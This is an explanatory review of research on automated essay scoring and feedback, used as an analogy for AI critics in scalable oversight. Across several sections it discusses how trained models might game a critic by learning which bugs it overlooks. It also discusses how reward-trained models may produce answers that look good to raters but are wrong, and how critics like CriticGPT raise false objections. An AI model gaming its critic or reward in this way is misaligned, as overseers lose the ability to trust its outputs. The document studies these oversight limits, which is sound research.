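# What automated essay feedback shows about the limits of AI critics in overseeing other AI systems

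## What are automated essay feedback and AI critics, and why compare them?

Automated essay scoring uses software to give an essay a mark meant to match a trained human's. Automated essay feedback uses software to comment on an essay, with or without a mark, to help the writer revise or learn. Researchers often call it automated writing evaluation. Both were developed because marking by hand is expensive. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, has used a scoring program called e-rater since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes its use as the second marker, alongside a human, on the essay section of the GMAT, a business-school admission test. Language models now do much of this work. *Generative artificial intelligence for automated writing evaluation*, a review of 96 studies published between 2022 and early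 2025, found that written feedback was their most common use in the field, ahead of scoring and language editing.

An AI critic is a model that writes a critique of another model's output, or of its own. Some AI developers want critics because their systems produce more code and argument than people can check, and increasingly produce work that people struggle to check at all. As with automated essay feedback in the classroom, software judges the work, a person should make the final decision, and the student or model that produced the work adapts to the judgement. Researchers have studied automated essay feedback since the 1960s.

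### How software turns an essay into a mark and comments

Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. Page, in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, recounts the procedure. At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program counted 30 surface features, among them commas, prepositions, spelling errors, average word length and the length of the essay. A linear regression then found the weights that best reproduced the teachers' judgements:

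predicted mark = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀x₃₀

Each x is one of the counts, measured in standard deviations from the average essay, and each w is its weight. To mark a new essay, the program multiplies each of these values by its weight and adds the results. The two largest weights were for essay length (0.32) and variation in word length (0.30). If two essays matched on every other count but one was a standard deviation longer, its mark would be about a third of a standard deviation higher.

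Page tested the weights on 138 essays that had not been used to set them. The correlations among the five judges (four teachers and the computer) ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and a reader of the table could not tell which judge was the computer. Page also acknowledged that the programs largely ignored word order, and that writing suitable comments would in some cases be difficult for any system Page could foresee.

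By 2006 e-rater produced both. It used ten features, most of them based on things a teacher would recognise: rates of error in grammar, usage, mechanics and style, two measures of organisation and development, two of general word choice, and two that compared the essay's vocabulary with that of essays already marked on the same topic. The program took a weighted average of the ten and rescaled it so that its marks had the same average and spread as a human marker's. Organisation and development carried the most weight, and topic vocabulary only about 15%. The program assessed organisation only by labelling the parts of the essay (thesis, main points, support, conclusion) and measuring how far they fell short of a five-paragraph template.

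The comments came from the same analysis. To find grammatical errors, the software first learned from a large body of edited prose how often pairs of adjacent words and parts of speech occur. It then flagged pairs in the student's essay that are rare in edited prose. It also pointed out repeated words, very long sentences and missing parts of the template. Criterion, an ETS writing service, showed these findings to students, and e-rater used the error counts in calculating the mark.

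Neural networks did away with the list of features. Taghipour and Ng (2016), in *A Neural Approach to Automated Essay Scoring*, built a network that converts each word into 50 numbers, passes these in order through a recurrent layer (a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones), averages the results over the whole essay and compresses the average into a single number between 0 and 1. Training starts from essays that people have marked. The network predicts a mark for each, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal values to shrink the mean squared error:

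error = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − sᵢ*)²

Here N is the number of essays, sᵢ is the predicted mark for essay i and sᵢ* is the human mark. The best version scored 0.761 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.705 for a strong feature-based program. But nobody had chosen the network's features, so nobody could list what had earned an essay its mark. The network also produced no comments. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Score Prediction* that the small text-encoding models that still compete well on scoring also cannot write feedback without an extra component.

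Large language models can do both, and a teacher can prompt them in plain language. The simplest prompt, like those used in *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026), contains the essay and a request for one whole number within a stated range. More often, the prompt also includes a rubric, which lists criteria and describes the work that earns each level. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists other usual additions, including a few example essays with their marks, a role such as "experienced science teacher", and an instruction to reason step by step before answering. It also cites research in which rephrasing a question or reordering the examples changed a model's answers, which amounts to measurement error in a scoring program.

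When a model writes comments, the prompt also determines whether it explains someone else's judgement or has to form its own. In *FeedEval* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.1 for feedback, sometimes supplying the mark a human had given and sometimes only the rubric.

Developers can also train a language model to mark essays and comment on them. Jin and colleagues' model writes its comments first and then the mark. During training, its reward depends on how close the mark is to the human one. At intervals, the reward also depends on how many of 166 yes-or-no criteria a second language model judges the comments to meet. Jin and colleagues added this reward because training on marks alone can make the comments worse.

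Giving a model a rubric does not guarantee that the rubric's criteria control the mark. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) tested this in 25 open models, using responses from a Taiwanese test of academic English. They took good responses and had a language model damage one quality at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. By comparing a scorer's internal activity on the originals and the damaged copies, they found a "direction" for each criterion. They could then change the mark by pushing the activity along that direction. If the scorer treated grammar separately, a push along the grammar direction should have affected a response with damaged grammar much more than a push along another criterion's direction. But pushes along the wrong criterion's direction worked almost as well, and the advantage of the right one was only about 2% of the effect. The models were small (at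 most about 10 billion parameters) and had not been trained to follow instructions, so the finding may not hold for large commercial models. It did hold for the seven models whose marks agreed best with human raters. Human markers also let a general impression influence their marks on separate criteria, and the models may have learned to do the same.

### Proxies and effect sizes

Page coined two words to distinguish what a teacher cares about from what a program counts. A "trin" is a quality of intrinsic interest, such as apt word choice. A "prox", now called a *proxy*, is something measurable that tends to accompany that quality and can stand in for it, such as the share of uncommon words. Length is the standard example of a proxy because human raters tend to give longer essays higher scores, as Education Week (1995) reported in an article on Page's software.

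A proxy can predict human ratings surprisingly well. In 1966 Page had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers rating each essay. The same 30 counts predicted the ratings for creativity (a multiple correlation of 0.71) slightly better than those for mechanics (0.69), though none of the counts measures originality. Attali and Burstein concluded from results of this kind that a program measuring only length could agree with human markers almost as well as the markers agree with each other, yet would plainly not be a valid test of writing. High agreement on ordinary essays therefore doesn't show whether a program measures quality or something that usually accompanies it, and the difference starts to matter when writers learn what the program rewards.

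Studies of whether feedback helps usually report an effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

M₁ and M₂ are the averages and SD is the standard deviation. Some studies report g, which is d with a correction for small samples. An effect of 0.5 moves an average student to about the 70th percentile. On the six-point scales that Attali and Burstein analysed, single human marks had a standard deviation of 1.31, so an effect of 0.5 would be about two-thirds of a point.

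The formula works on any scores, regardless of their source. If the program that advised the students also marks their final drafts, a large d could mean that the students write better, or only that they did what the program rewards. Distinguishing the two requires an independent measure, which is an outcome judged by a person or system other than the one that gave the feedback.

### Critics, critiques and scalable oversight

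A mark is a number or a verdict, such as "four out of six." A critique is a written account of the faults in a piece of work. It might include the claim that "the third paragraph contradicts the thesis," which anyone who has the essay can check. Giving a mark and writing a critique take different abilities. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave models long solutions to hard problems and asked whether each solution was flawed and where the flaw was. On one set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as two other models at judging whether a solution was flawed, but worse at identifying the actual error.

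AI researchers took up critiques as a possible solution to the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues described it in 2016 as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues described it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Teachers with many essays to mark mostly face the shortage of time in the first definition, rather than the shortage of ability in the second.

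The problem matters because developers train models on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to increase the predicted score, called the reward. If people judge carelessly, or cannot judge, the model may learn to produce answers that look good to them but are wrong in ways they miss. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave this as a reason to build critics in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Their proposal depends on the assumption that judging a critique is easier than judging the work itself, much as confirming a bug is easier than finding one.

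OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives an example of an AI critic working well. ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". A second model, CriticGPT, objected that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass, and recommended a stricter test. A person could easily miss this flaw but can confirm it in a minute once it is pointed out, since "/safedir-old" also starts with "/safedir". The person must then decide whether the objection is valid and how to rate the answer, because CriticGPT also objected to faults that did not exist.

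Critics have since moved into daily use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a model that reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI. The human author of the change can act on its comments or ignore them. They found that a reviewer that works well for people makes a poor training reward, and vice versa. In training, they want a check to catch as many errors as possible, even if it raises false alarms. People soon stop using a reviewer that raises many false alarms, so its comments to them have to be worth the time they take to verify.

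A critique can also go back to the model that did the work, which is closer to how students receive feedback. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a weaker model comment on a stronger one's answers, which the stronger model then revised. The weaker model only had to suggest a direction that was not misleading, and could do so without solving the problem or picking the right answer.

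### The comparison and its four worries

The roles line up as follows.

| Role | Essay feedback | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the work and adapts to the judgement | Student | Trained model |
| The work | Essay | Output, such as code or an answer |
| Turns the work into a number | Automated scorer | Reward |
| Describes the faults in words | Comment | Critique |
| Should have the final say | Teacher | Overseer: a person, or a person with AI help |

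This comparison is an analogy, and each row of it needs testing. A fourteen-year-old revising a draft and a model going through thousands of training updates may differ in ways that matter more than the structure they share, so a finding about essays needs a further argument before it counts as evidence about AI oversight. The analogy's immediate use is to make some worries about AI critics concrete enough to look for in schools.

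One worry is that the student or model may not learn from the feedback. A student can accept every correction and write the next essay no better, and a model can fix whatever the critic mentions and keep making the same kind of mistake. Another worry is gaming, which means raising the score without improving the work. A student might pad an essay for a program that rewards length, and a model might learn which kinds of bugs its critic overlooks.

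Convergence is harder to see in a single piece of work. If thousands of students revise to suit one scorer, their essays may become more alike, or closer to whatever the scorer rewards, and models trained against one critic could lose variety in the same way. Finally, an automated scorer's standard for good writing may differ from teachers' standards, and a critic may flag faults its overseer does not mind while missing the ones that matter.

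## Do students write better, and learn more, after automated feedback?

Students who get automated feedback usually write better afterwards than students who get none. The advantage averages about half a standard deviation in published studies, but it varies so much that the average is a poor predictor for any one classroom. There is weaker evidence that automated feedback works better than a teacher's comments, or that students learn something they can use later without the software.

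Part of the difficulty is that "improvement" can mean a better draft or a student who has learned to write better. Suppose a program tells a student that the second paragraph lacks evidence, and the student adds some. The draft is now better, but to find out whether the student has learned anything, a study has to measure the next essay, written on another topic without the program, and not only the revised draft.

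### What the pooled studies found

In the meta-analysis *Automated feedback and writing*, Fleckenstein and colleagues (2023) combined the results of 20 earlier studies into one estimate. They selected the studies, which covered 2,828 students, from 4,462 search results. Every study compared students who got automated feedback on their own writing with a control group that got no feedback, comments from a teacher or classmates, or a more basic version of the software's feedback. Some interventions lasted 50 minutes and others a whole semester.

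Where a study had tested students beforehand, Fleckenstein and colleagues compared how much each group gained, and not just where it finished:

d = (gain of feedback group − gain of control group) / SD of pre-test scores

They did this because they allowed studies without random assignment, in which one group may be ahead from the start. The average effect was g = 0.55, compared with 0.77 when they used final scores alone. The two estimates don't differ significantly, but earlier meta-analyses relied on final scores, which may be one reason Zhai and Ma found 0.86. Ngo, Chen and Lai, who looked only at people writing English as a second or foreign language, found 0.59.

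The spread matters more than the average here. The 20 studies reported 84 effects between them, because one study might measure grammar, content and overall quality. Fleckenstein and colleagues used a model that separates chance variation from real differences between the outcomes within a study and between the studies themselves. Nearly all the real variation lay between studies (a variance of 0.51, against 0.02 within them). From these figures one can work out a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study would probably fall:

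0.55 ± 2.1 × √(0.51 + 0.02 + 0.17²) = −1.02 to 2.12

The 0.17 is the standard error of the average, and 2.1 is the multiplier for 95% coverage with 20 studies. The average is fairly secure, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. But if the true effects follow a bell curve, a little over one in five is below zero, meaning students in those settings would have done better in the control group.

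Fleckenstein and colleagues then looked for study characteristics that might explain the spread. In the table, "n.s." marks an effect not significantly different from zero.

| Characteristic | Effects (g) | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Revision of the same text 0.27 (n.s.); new writing task 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Control group | No feedback 0.59; another kind of feedback 0.40 (n.s.) | 0.68 |
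| Time of test | Straight after 0.57; later follow-up 0.27 (n.s.) | 0.10 |
| Length of intervention | One or two sessions 0.18 (n.s.); longer 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Language | First language 0.40; second or foreign language 0.72 | 0.37 |

The top row is surprising because one would expect feedback to help more with the draft it comments on than with a new piece of writing. Fleckenstein and colleagues conclude from it that automated feedback affects learning to write, as opposed to performance in the moment. That conclusion is too strong, because although only one of the two effects is significant, the difference between them is not, and a gap of this size could easily arise by chance among 20 very different studies.

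The advantage on new tasks might come from longer use of the feedback. Longer interventions showed larger effects, and a study of new essays is more likely to run for weeks, while a revision study can fit into a single lesson. Fleckenstein and colleagues had too few studies to separate the effect of task type from that of duration.

In the follow-up row, the effect was half as large when researchers waited before testing, which is worrying if the goal is lasting learning. Like the other differences in the table, this one isn't significant at the usual threshold, though it comes closest.

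The whole analysis has two more limits. First, it covers only published journal articles. A statistical test found no sign that small studies with disappointing results were missing, but Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough check would need unpublished work. Second, they did not code who or what scored the outcome. If some studies used human raters and others used the software that gave the feedback, the 0.55 combines both kinds of scores.

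### Automated feedback against human feedback

Most students already have a teacher who comments on their essays, at least sometimes, so the useful comparison for their schools is between software and people. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) covers 41 articles with 4,813 students, and about four-fifths of the articles are on language and writing. Its main result is g = 0.25 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.60 and a much wider prediction interval, from −0.87 to 1.37. Only 11 of the 41 articles contributed to that result, because the others measured something else or used a different design. A separate analysis of 14 articles that tested students before and after feedback gave 0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.37 to 1.1.

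Neither average differs significantly from zero, but this doesn't show that AI and human feedback work equally well. Kaliisa and colleagues warn against that inference, then come close to making it when they call the result "evidence that AI is no less effective than human feedback". The analysis of final scores supports a limited version of the claim, since its interval makes an average disadvantage greater than about 0.1 unlikely. The analysis of gains doesn't, because a disadvantage of a third of a standard deviation is still consistent with the data.

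The final-score estimate is also sensitive to two outlying studies. Removing them lowers the estimate to 0.19 and narrows its interval to between 0.01 and 0.36, which makes the advantage for AI smaller but statistically significant.

One of the subgroup results seems to contain a mistake. On gains, Kaliisa and colleagues report 0.72 for AI against teachers and −0.82 for AI against classmates, and conclude that teachers give better feedback than classmates do. But by their own convention, a positive number means that AI feedback did better, so these figures put classmates ahead of AI and AI ahead of teachers. Either the signs or the interpretation must be wrong, and the comparison shouldn't be relied on until someone rechecks it.

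These averages provide little evidence about current language models. Kaliisa and colleagues searched the literature in January 2024. Twenty of the articles they included tested rule-based programs such as Grammarly, and only five tested generative AI.

Newer syntheses have not closed the gap. Luo and colleagues pooled 43 studies of AI feedback on English writing in higher education and found an average effect of g = 0.58, almost the same as for the older tools. Effects were larger when teachers also gave feedback. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of LLM-Generated Feedback on Assessed Writing Outcomes*, presented at an education conference in April 2026, focuses on language models and second-language writers and describes the existing findings as "fragmented and inconsistent across studies".

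Older studies also give some support to combining AI with a teacher. Kaliisa and colleagues found 11 comparisons between a teacher working with AI and a teacher working alone. Six significantly favoured the combination on some outcome, and one significantly favoured the teacher alone. This count is weak evidence, because the outcomes ranged from essay scores to the number of essays students wrote. A recent trial tested the combination far more carefully.

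### The FeedbackWriter trial

The trial in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) involved 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan in early 2025. Each student wrote two essays that applied economics to real events, such as the effects of a tax on agricultural water use. For each essay, the student submitted a draft, received comments from a teaching assistant and revised it. Each essay had a rubric of about 35 yes-or-no items on economic understanding, such as whether the student explained that both consumers and producers bear the burden of a tax. The rubric did not assess the prose.

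In the AI condition, assistants worked in a program called FeedbackWriter. For each rubric item, GPT-4o picked out the relevant sentences in the essay, judged whether the student had met the item, and drafted a comment. It was told to hint at the problem without giving the answer. If a student had considered only how the tax affects consumers, the draft comment began with a question about who bears the burden of the tax. The assistant could insert, edit or ignore the comment, and the student saw only what an assistant had approved. In the comparison condition, assistants had the same screen, rubric and bank of comments from earlier years, but no AI suggestions.

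Lu and colleagues randomly assigned assistants, along with the sections they taught, to conditions, then swapped the conditions for the second essay. Every assistant therefore worked under both conditions, which matters because there were only 11 of them and one unusually good assistant could distort a simple comparison. Exam scores from before the trial did not differ significantly between the groups.

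Students whose assistants had AI suggestions improved more. On a scale of 0 to 100, their average rose from 47 on the first draft to 69 on the final one, compared with 50 to 67 in the comparison condition. The raw gap between final drafts is only 2 points, but the AI group started lower, and more of its essays came from the first assignment, where final scores were lower. After adjusting for both, Lu and colleagues estimate an advantage of 5 points (d = 0.50), or about two extra rubric items.

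Final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so a 5-point gain is an effect size of about 0.3 by the ordinary formula. The figure of 0.50 presumably comes from dividing by the smaller spread that remains after the model accounts for first drafts, students and assistants. If so, 0.50 is the gain relative to the variation among otherwise similar students, and it would be smaller relative to the variation across the whole class.

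Students in the AI condition also got far more feedback. On the first drafts of the first essay, assistants gave an average of 10.5 comments with AI and 6.6 without it. On the second essay, the averages were 15.1 and 7.5. Feedback averaged 286 words with AI and 157 without it, though the assistants spent about as long on each essay either way. Getting more feedback in the same time is a benefit, but the trial can't separate the effect of better comments from the effect of more comments. Final drafts scored about half a point higher for each additional AI-written criticism the assistant adopted, but this is only a correlation, since the assistants chose when to adopt one.

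#### The AI scorer

GPT-4o scored all these drafts using the same steps that FeedbackWriter used to decide what needed a comment, so in effect the same program helped show students what was missing and then checked whether they had added it.

Lu and colleagues give several reasons for not using the assistants' marks. Marks on first drafts were provisional and never went on record. The assistants also differed considerably in how strictly they marked, despite repeated meetings to agree on standards. The AI's scores were more consistent. The class was also too large for one person to mark every essay.

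To check the AI scorer, an expert spent more than 13 hours marking 60 randomly chosen essays, making 2,100 yes-or-no judgements. The scorer, GPT-4o, agreed with 84.6% of them. Two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each agreed with about 86%. This small improvement suggests that some of the disagreement comes from ambiguous rubric items or from the expert, rather than from GPT-4o's limitations.

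Language models can be biased towards text that they wrote themselves. Lu and colleagues reply that students wrote these essays and that the comments withheld the answers. This answers the worry about self-preference well, but a scorer that shares the adviser's mistakes can favour the adviser's students even without a bias towards its own writing. Two kinds of mistake could have this effect.

Suppose the rubric asks for the term "substitutes in consumption", a student writes only "substitutes", and GPT-4o is too lenient and accepts it, as Lu and colleagues say it often did. An assistant working without AI notices the omission, and the student corrects it. GPT-4o gives no credit for the correction because it had already counted the item as met.

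Suppose the model is too strict, as the assistants described it. It marks an adequate explanation as missing, the assistant passes the comment on, and the student rewrites the explanation until it meets the model's criteria. The scorer then records an improvement that a human reader might not see. A student in the comparison condition who wrote the same explanation gets neither the comment nor the recorded gain.

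Assistants overrode 11.3% of the AI's judgements, so they will have stopped some of these errors from reaching students. But at 84.6% accuracy, the AI makes about five wrong judgements per essay, and the whole effect is about two items. If the errors fall equally on both groups, they mostly cancel out. The overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether the errors are evenly split, because it isn't broken down by group.

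#### The quiz

The day after the final draft was due, students could take an extra-credit quiz on the economics covered in the essay. Human markers graded the quiz without knowing each student's condition. The advantage disappeared on this independent measure. Lu and colleagues estimate the difference at −0.7 percentage points, which is not significant.

The raw average was higher in the AI condition (59%) than in the comparison condition (56%), but the mix of quizzes alone would produce a gap of about 3 points. The second quiz was harder, with scores about 35 points lower, and it made up 59% of the quizzes in the comparison condition and 49% in the AI condition.

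A more serious objection is that the statistical model adjusts for the quality of the final draft. If AI-assisted feedback helps students learn by improving their drafts, this adjustment removes some of the benefit the model is meant to detect. The published numbers allow a rough correction. Each extra point on the final draft was associated with 0.09 more points on the quiz, so a draft that scored 5 points higher would correspond to about 0.45 more quiz points. Adding that back gives a total of about −0.25 points, which still shows no benefit.

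Lu and colleagues suggest that students had too little practice. A rubric item such as proposing a policy to correct a market failure gives a student one chance to practise the idea during revision, which may not be enough to improve a quiz score. They recommend larger samples and repeated practice across several assignments. Repeated practice is a plausible remedy, but the case for larger samples is less persuasive. The reported figures imply a 95% interval from about −2 to +0.6 points, and even with the correction above, a benefit of much more than a point looks unlikely. A larger sample would mostly confirm that one round of revision did very little for quiz scores compared with what human feedback already did.

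The quiz also has weaknesses. It was optional, and a smaller share of the AI group took it both times (77% overall, against 85%). Lu and colleagues did not find this difference significant, but the comparison would shift if the missing students were mostly weak or mostly strong. The quiz also came too soon after the revision to show what students remembered a month later.

### Randomised trials and test scores in schools

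Economics undergraduates with trained assistants are very different from a typical school class. A randomised trial of MI Write, a program that scores and comments on essays, comes closest to testing ordinary school use. It took place in grades 7 and 8 during the 2021–22 school year. According to Mathematica's *Study Methods for Briefs about MI Write Research Findings* (2023), MI Write's own team designed and conducted the study with Joshua Wilson of the University of Delaware, and Mathematica, a research company, provided technical assistance.

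Mathematica's *Teaching and Learning Writing with MI Write* (2023) reports that the program raised students' confidence as writers and teachers' confidence in teaching writing, and that teachers made more use of evidence-based methods. But the program had "inconsistent impacts on the quality of students' writing". In *Writing motivation and ability profiles and transition during a technology-based writing intervention*, Cruz Cordero, Wilson and colleagues (2023) concluded that, in schools serving priority populations, access to automated feedback was not enough to produce meaningful changes in students' writing or motivation.

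The program may not help much, or the classes may not have used it enough. Wilson, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *Middle school teachers' implementation and perceptions of automated writing evaluation*, studied 19 teachers from the MI Write trial and found that they used the program unevenly and less than the trial expected, though most of them liked it. A crowded curriculum, existing workload and the amount of support from administrators seemed to limit its use. The disappointing average still matters to a school deciding whether to buy the program, because its own teachers will probably be just as busy. It is weaker evidence about whether the comments themselves are any good.

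Two other school experiments found small advantages. Mathematica also evaluated Ecree, an essay-feedback program that Newsela now sells as Newsela Writing. According to Newsela, half the teachers, chosen at random, received access, and 1,828 students in grades 8 to 11 took part. Mathematica's *Teaching and Learning Writing with Ecree* (2023) concludes that the program "likely improved" students' writing, especially for weaker writers. Newsela (2025) reports an overall gain of 10 percentile points, equivalent to an effect size of about 0.25, which did not reach the study's threshold for significance. These teachers also used the program less than intended.

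The other experiment gave randomly chosen students access to Write-On with Cambi!, a writing tool. *The Impact of an NLP-Based Writing Tool on Student Writing* (Sairam, Burkhardt and Lottridge, 2025) reports preliminary effects of 0.25 to 0.26 on three aspects of argumentative essays, with marked differences between classrooms. Two trials are limited evidence, and the effect in one was not statistically significant, but both estimates are about half the average that Fleckenstein and colleagues found.

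Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Large-Scale Automated Writing Evaluation Implementation*, used a much larger sample, but their comparison is less certain. They examined 337,473 students in grades 4 to 11 in the first year of Utah Compose, a program the state introduced in all its schools. Students who used it more often did better on the state English language arts test, which is separate from the program, than similar students who used it less or not at all. The effects varied between demographic groups.

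Nobody assigned these students to use the program often, so Huang and Wilson had to construct a fair comparison. They used a machine-learning method that estimates each student's probability, p, of being a frequent user from their records. The standard procedure then gives each infrequent user a weight of p/(1 − p), so one with an 80% probability gets a weight of 4 and one with a 20% probability gets a weight of 1/4. After weighting, the infrequent users should resemble the frequent ones on everything the method took into account.

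Huang and Wilson describe the result as strong evidence for a causal effect. The weighting removes the obvious differences, but not those missing from the records. For example, an energetic teacher who sets an essay every fortnight will have students who use the program often and might do well on the state test anyway. Frequent users also write more, so even if using the program caused the higher scores, the benefit could come from the extra practice rather than the comments.

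### Why the judge and the comparison group matter

The meta-analysis by Fleckenstein and colleagues found more benefit on new essays than on revisions, while the Michigan study by Lu and colleagues found a benefit on revisions and none on a later test. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the difference in the meta-analysis is not significant and the later tests measured different skills. In the meta-analysis, a new task was another piece of writing, where a student can reuse a habit such as checking each paragraph for evidence. The Michigan quiz tested economics, and learning to write fuller explanations helps little on a multiple-choice question about market failure. Length of use may also matter. Michigan students had a single round of comments before each quiz, and in the meta-analysis, interventions of one or two sessions had an effect of only 0.18.

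Automated feedback can probably teach students something about writing if they use it for long enough, but fixing one draft with it probably teaches them little more about the essay's subject than ordinary feedback would. Neither study tests this directly. A direct test would have one group of students use the feedback for several months, then have every student write a new essay without it, for markers who don't know which group each student was in.

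GPT-4o both advised the students and scored their revisions, so we can't tell from the gain in the Michigan scores whether the advice was good or students merely followed it.

State tests and quizzes avoid this problem because they are separate from the feedback, but they also measure much that the feedback didn't address, so a real improvement in writing may barely affect the scores. The best judge of a revised essay is someone who reads the essay itself, applies the course's standards and doesn't know which feedback the student received.

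In Michigan, an expert could have marked a sample of the final drafts. Lu and colleagues ruled out marking all 1,366 essays because it would have taken about 300 hours, given that the expert needed a little over 13 hours to mark 60. But a simple comparison needs only about 130 final drafts, or 28 hours of marking, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. If the effect is nearer to 0.3, it needs about 350 drafts and 76 hours. Lu and colleagues list the AI scorer as a limitation and call for the study to be repeated with reliable human scores.

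The comparison group can change the apparent effect just as much. Ngo and colleagues found an effect of 0.98 when they compared students with their own earlier work, but 0.59 when they compared students who had automated feedback with students who didn't. Students also improve over a term through lessons, practice and other causes, and a before-and-after comparison counts all of that improvement as an effect of the software. Such a comparison can also understate the effect. *Investigating the promise of automated writing evaluation for supporting formative writing assessment* (Wilson, Myers and Potter, 2022) followed 570 students in grades 3 to 5 and found that most groups did not improve between fall and spring. Without a control group, we can't know whether they would have got worse without the software.

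The meta-analysis by Fleckenstein and colleagues found an effect of 0.40 when automated feedback was compared with other kinds of feedback, and Kaliisa and colleagues found 0.25 when it was compared with human feedback. Neither effect was statistically significant. These estimates come from different sets of studies, so the decline may be partly accidental, but it would be expected if much of the benefit comes from getting any feedback at all.

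A control group without feedback is still a poor comparison if its students write by hand while the students with the software type, because the study then also tests the effect of typing. Wilson and Roscoe (2019), in *Automated Writing Evaluation and Feedback*, avoided this by randomly assigning sixth-grade classes to either Project Essay Grade Writing, named after Page's program, or Google Docs. Both groups typed, but only the first got automated scores and comments.

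Lu and colleagues used a demanding comparison group, whose feedback came from trained assistants with a detailed rubric and a stock of good comments. Matching that group on the quiz is a respectable result. Both groups may have learned a good deal from their feedback, so similar scores don't show that it taught them nothing. But no group received the AI's comments unedited, so the trial can't show how much the assistants' checking contributed.

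## How far do AI marks agree with teachers' marks, and with one another?

Agreement between language models and human markers ranges from none to almost perfect, depending on the model, its instructions and the essays. The best commercial models may now agree with a human marker about as closely as two human markers agree with each other, but the evidence for this comes from only 50 essays. Most models bunch their marks in the middle of the scale. They also tend to misjudge the same essays, so marks from several models add less information than they seem to.

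### Measuring agreement

Suppose a teacher and a model each mark six essays on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Model mark | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Squared gap | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The two marks are the same on 2 of the 6 essays (exact agreement) and within one point on 5 of the 6 (adjacent agreement). These figures give very different impressions of how well the marks agree, and neither corrects for agreement by chance. A marker who knows that most essays get a 3 can do quite well on both measures by giving every essay a 3 without reading it.

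Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) allows for luck and penalises large gaps more than small ones:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that got mark i from the human and mark j from the model. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if each marker gave each mark as often as before, but to essays chosen at random. K is the number of points on the scale. Since (K − 1)² appears in both the numerator and the denominator, it cancels, and a calculation by hand needs only the squared differences between marks, (i − j)².

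In the example, the squared gaps add up to 7. The chance figure comes from pairing each of the six human marks with each of the six model marks. The average squared gap across these 36 pairs is 3.5, so the total expected by chance for six essays is 21.

QWK = 1 − 7/21 = 0.67

If the model had given every essay a 3, it would have been within a point on half of them, but its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) would have been exactly 0.

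The example also shows score compression. The model gave only 2s, 3s and 4s, while the teacher used the whole scale. The weakest essay gained a point, the strongest lost two, and the model did not distinguish between the best three. The average marks were still close, at 3.3 for the model and 3.5 for the teacher, so comparing averages would have missed the compression. Li, Xiao and Mao (2026), in *Differences between human and AI scoring*, pooled 21 studies of English tests and found no significant average difference between AI and human marks, but they warn that a small average difference can hide large disagreements about individual students.

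Testing organisations often require a QWK of at least 0.70 before they use a scoring program. Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, trace this figure to guidelines from 2012. At 0.70, the program accounts for about half the variation in human marks (0.70² = 0.49). Under the same guidelines, the program's agreement with humans should be no more than 0.10 below the humans' agreement with each other. Xiong and colleagues describe values above 0.80 as strong agreement.

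### Why published results vary so much

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. The QWK values recorded for 38 of them ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many were below 0.70. One study alone reported values from 0.03 to 0.59 for different combinations of model, prompt and essay collection.

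Li, Chen and colleagues did not average the results across studies, because some studies reported only their best figure out of dozens and others reported an average or a range. The highest published values may therefore partly reflect the selection of the best results. Agreement tended to be higher when the prompt included a detailed rubric and example essays. It also tended to be higher on standard public collections than on essays from ordinary classrooms, so a school that reads only the results for public collections may expect too much agreement on its own students' essays.

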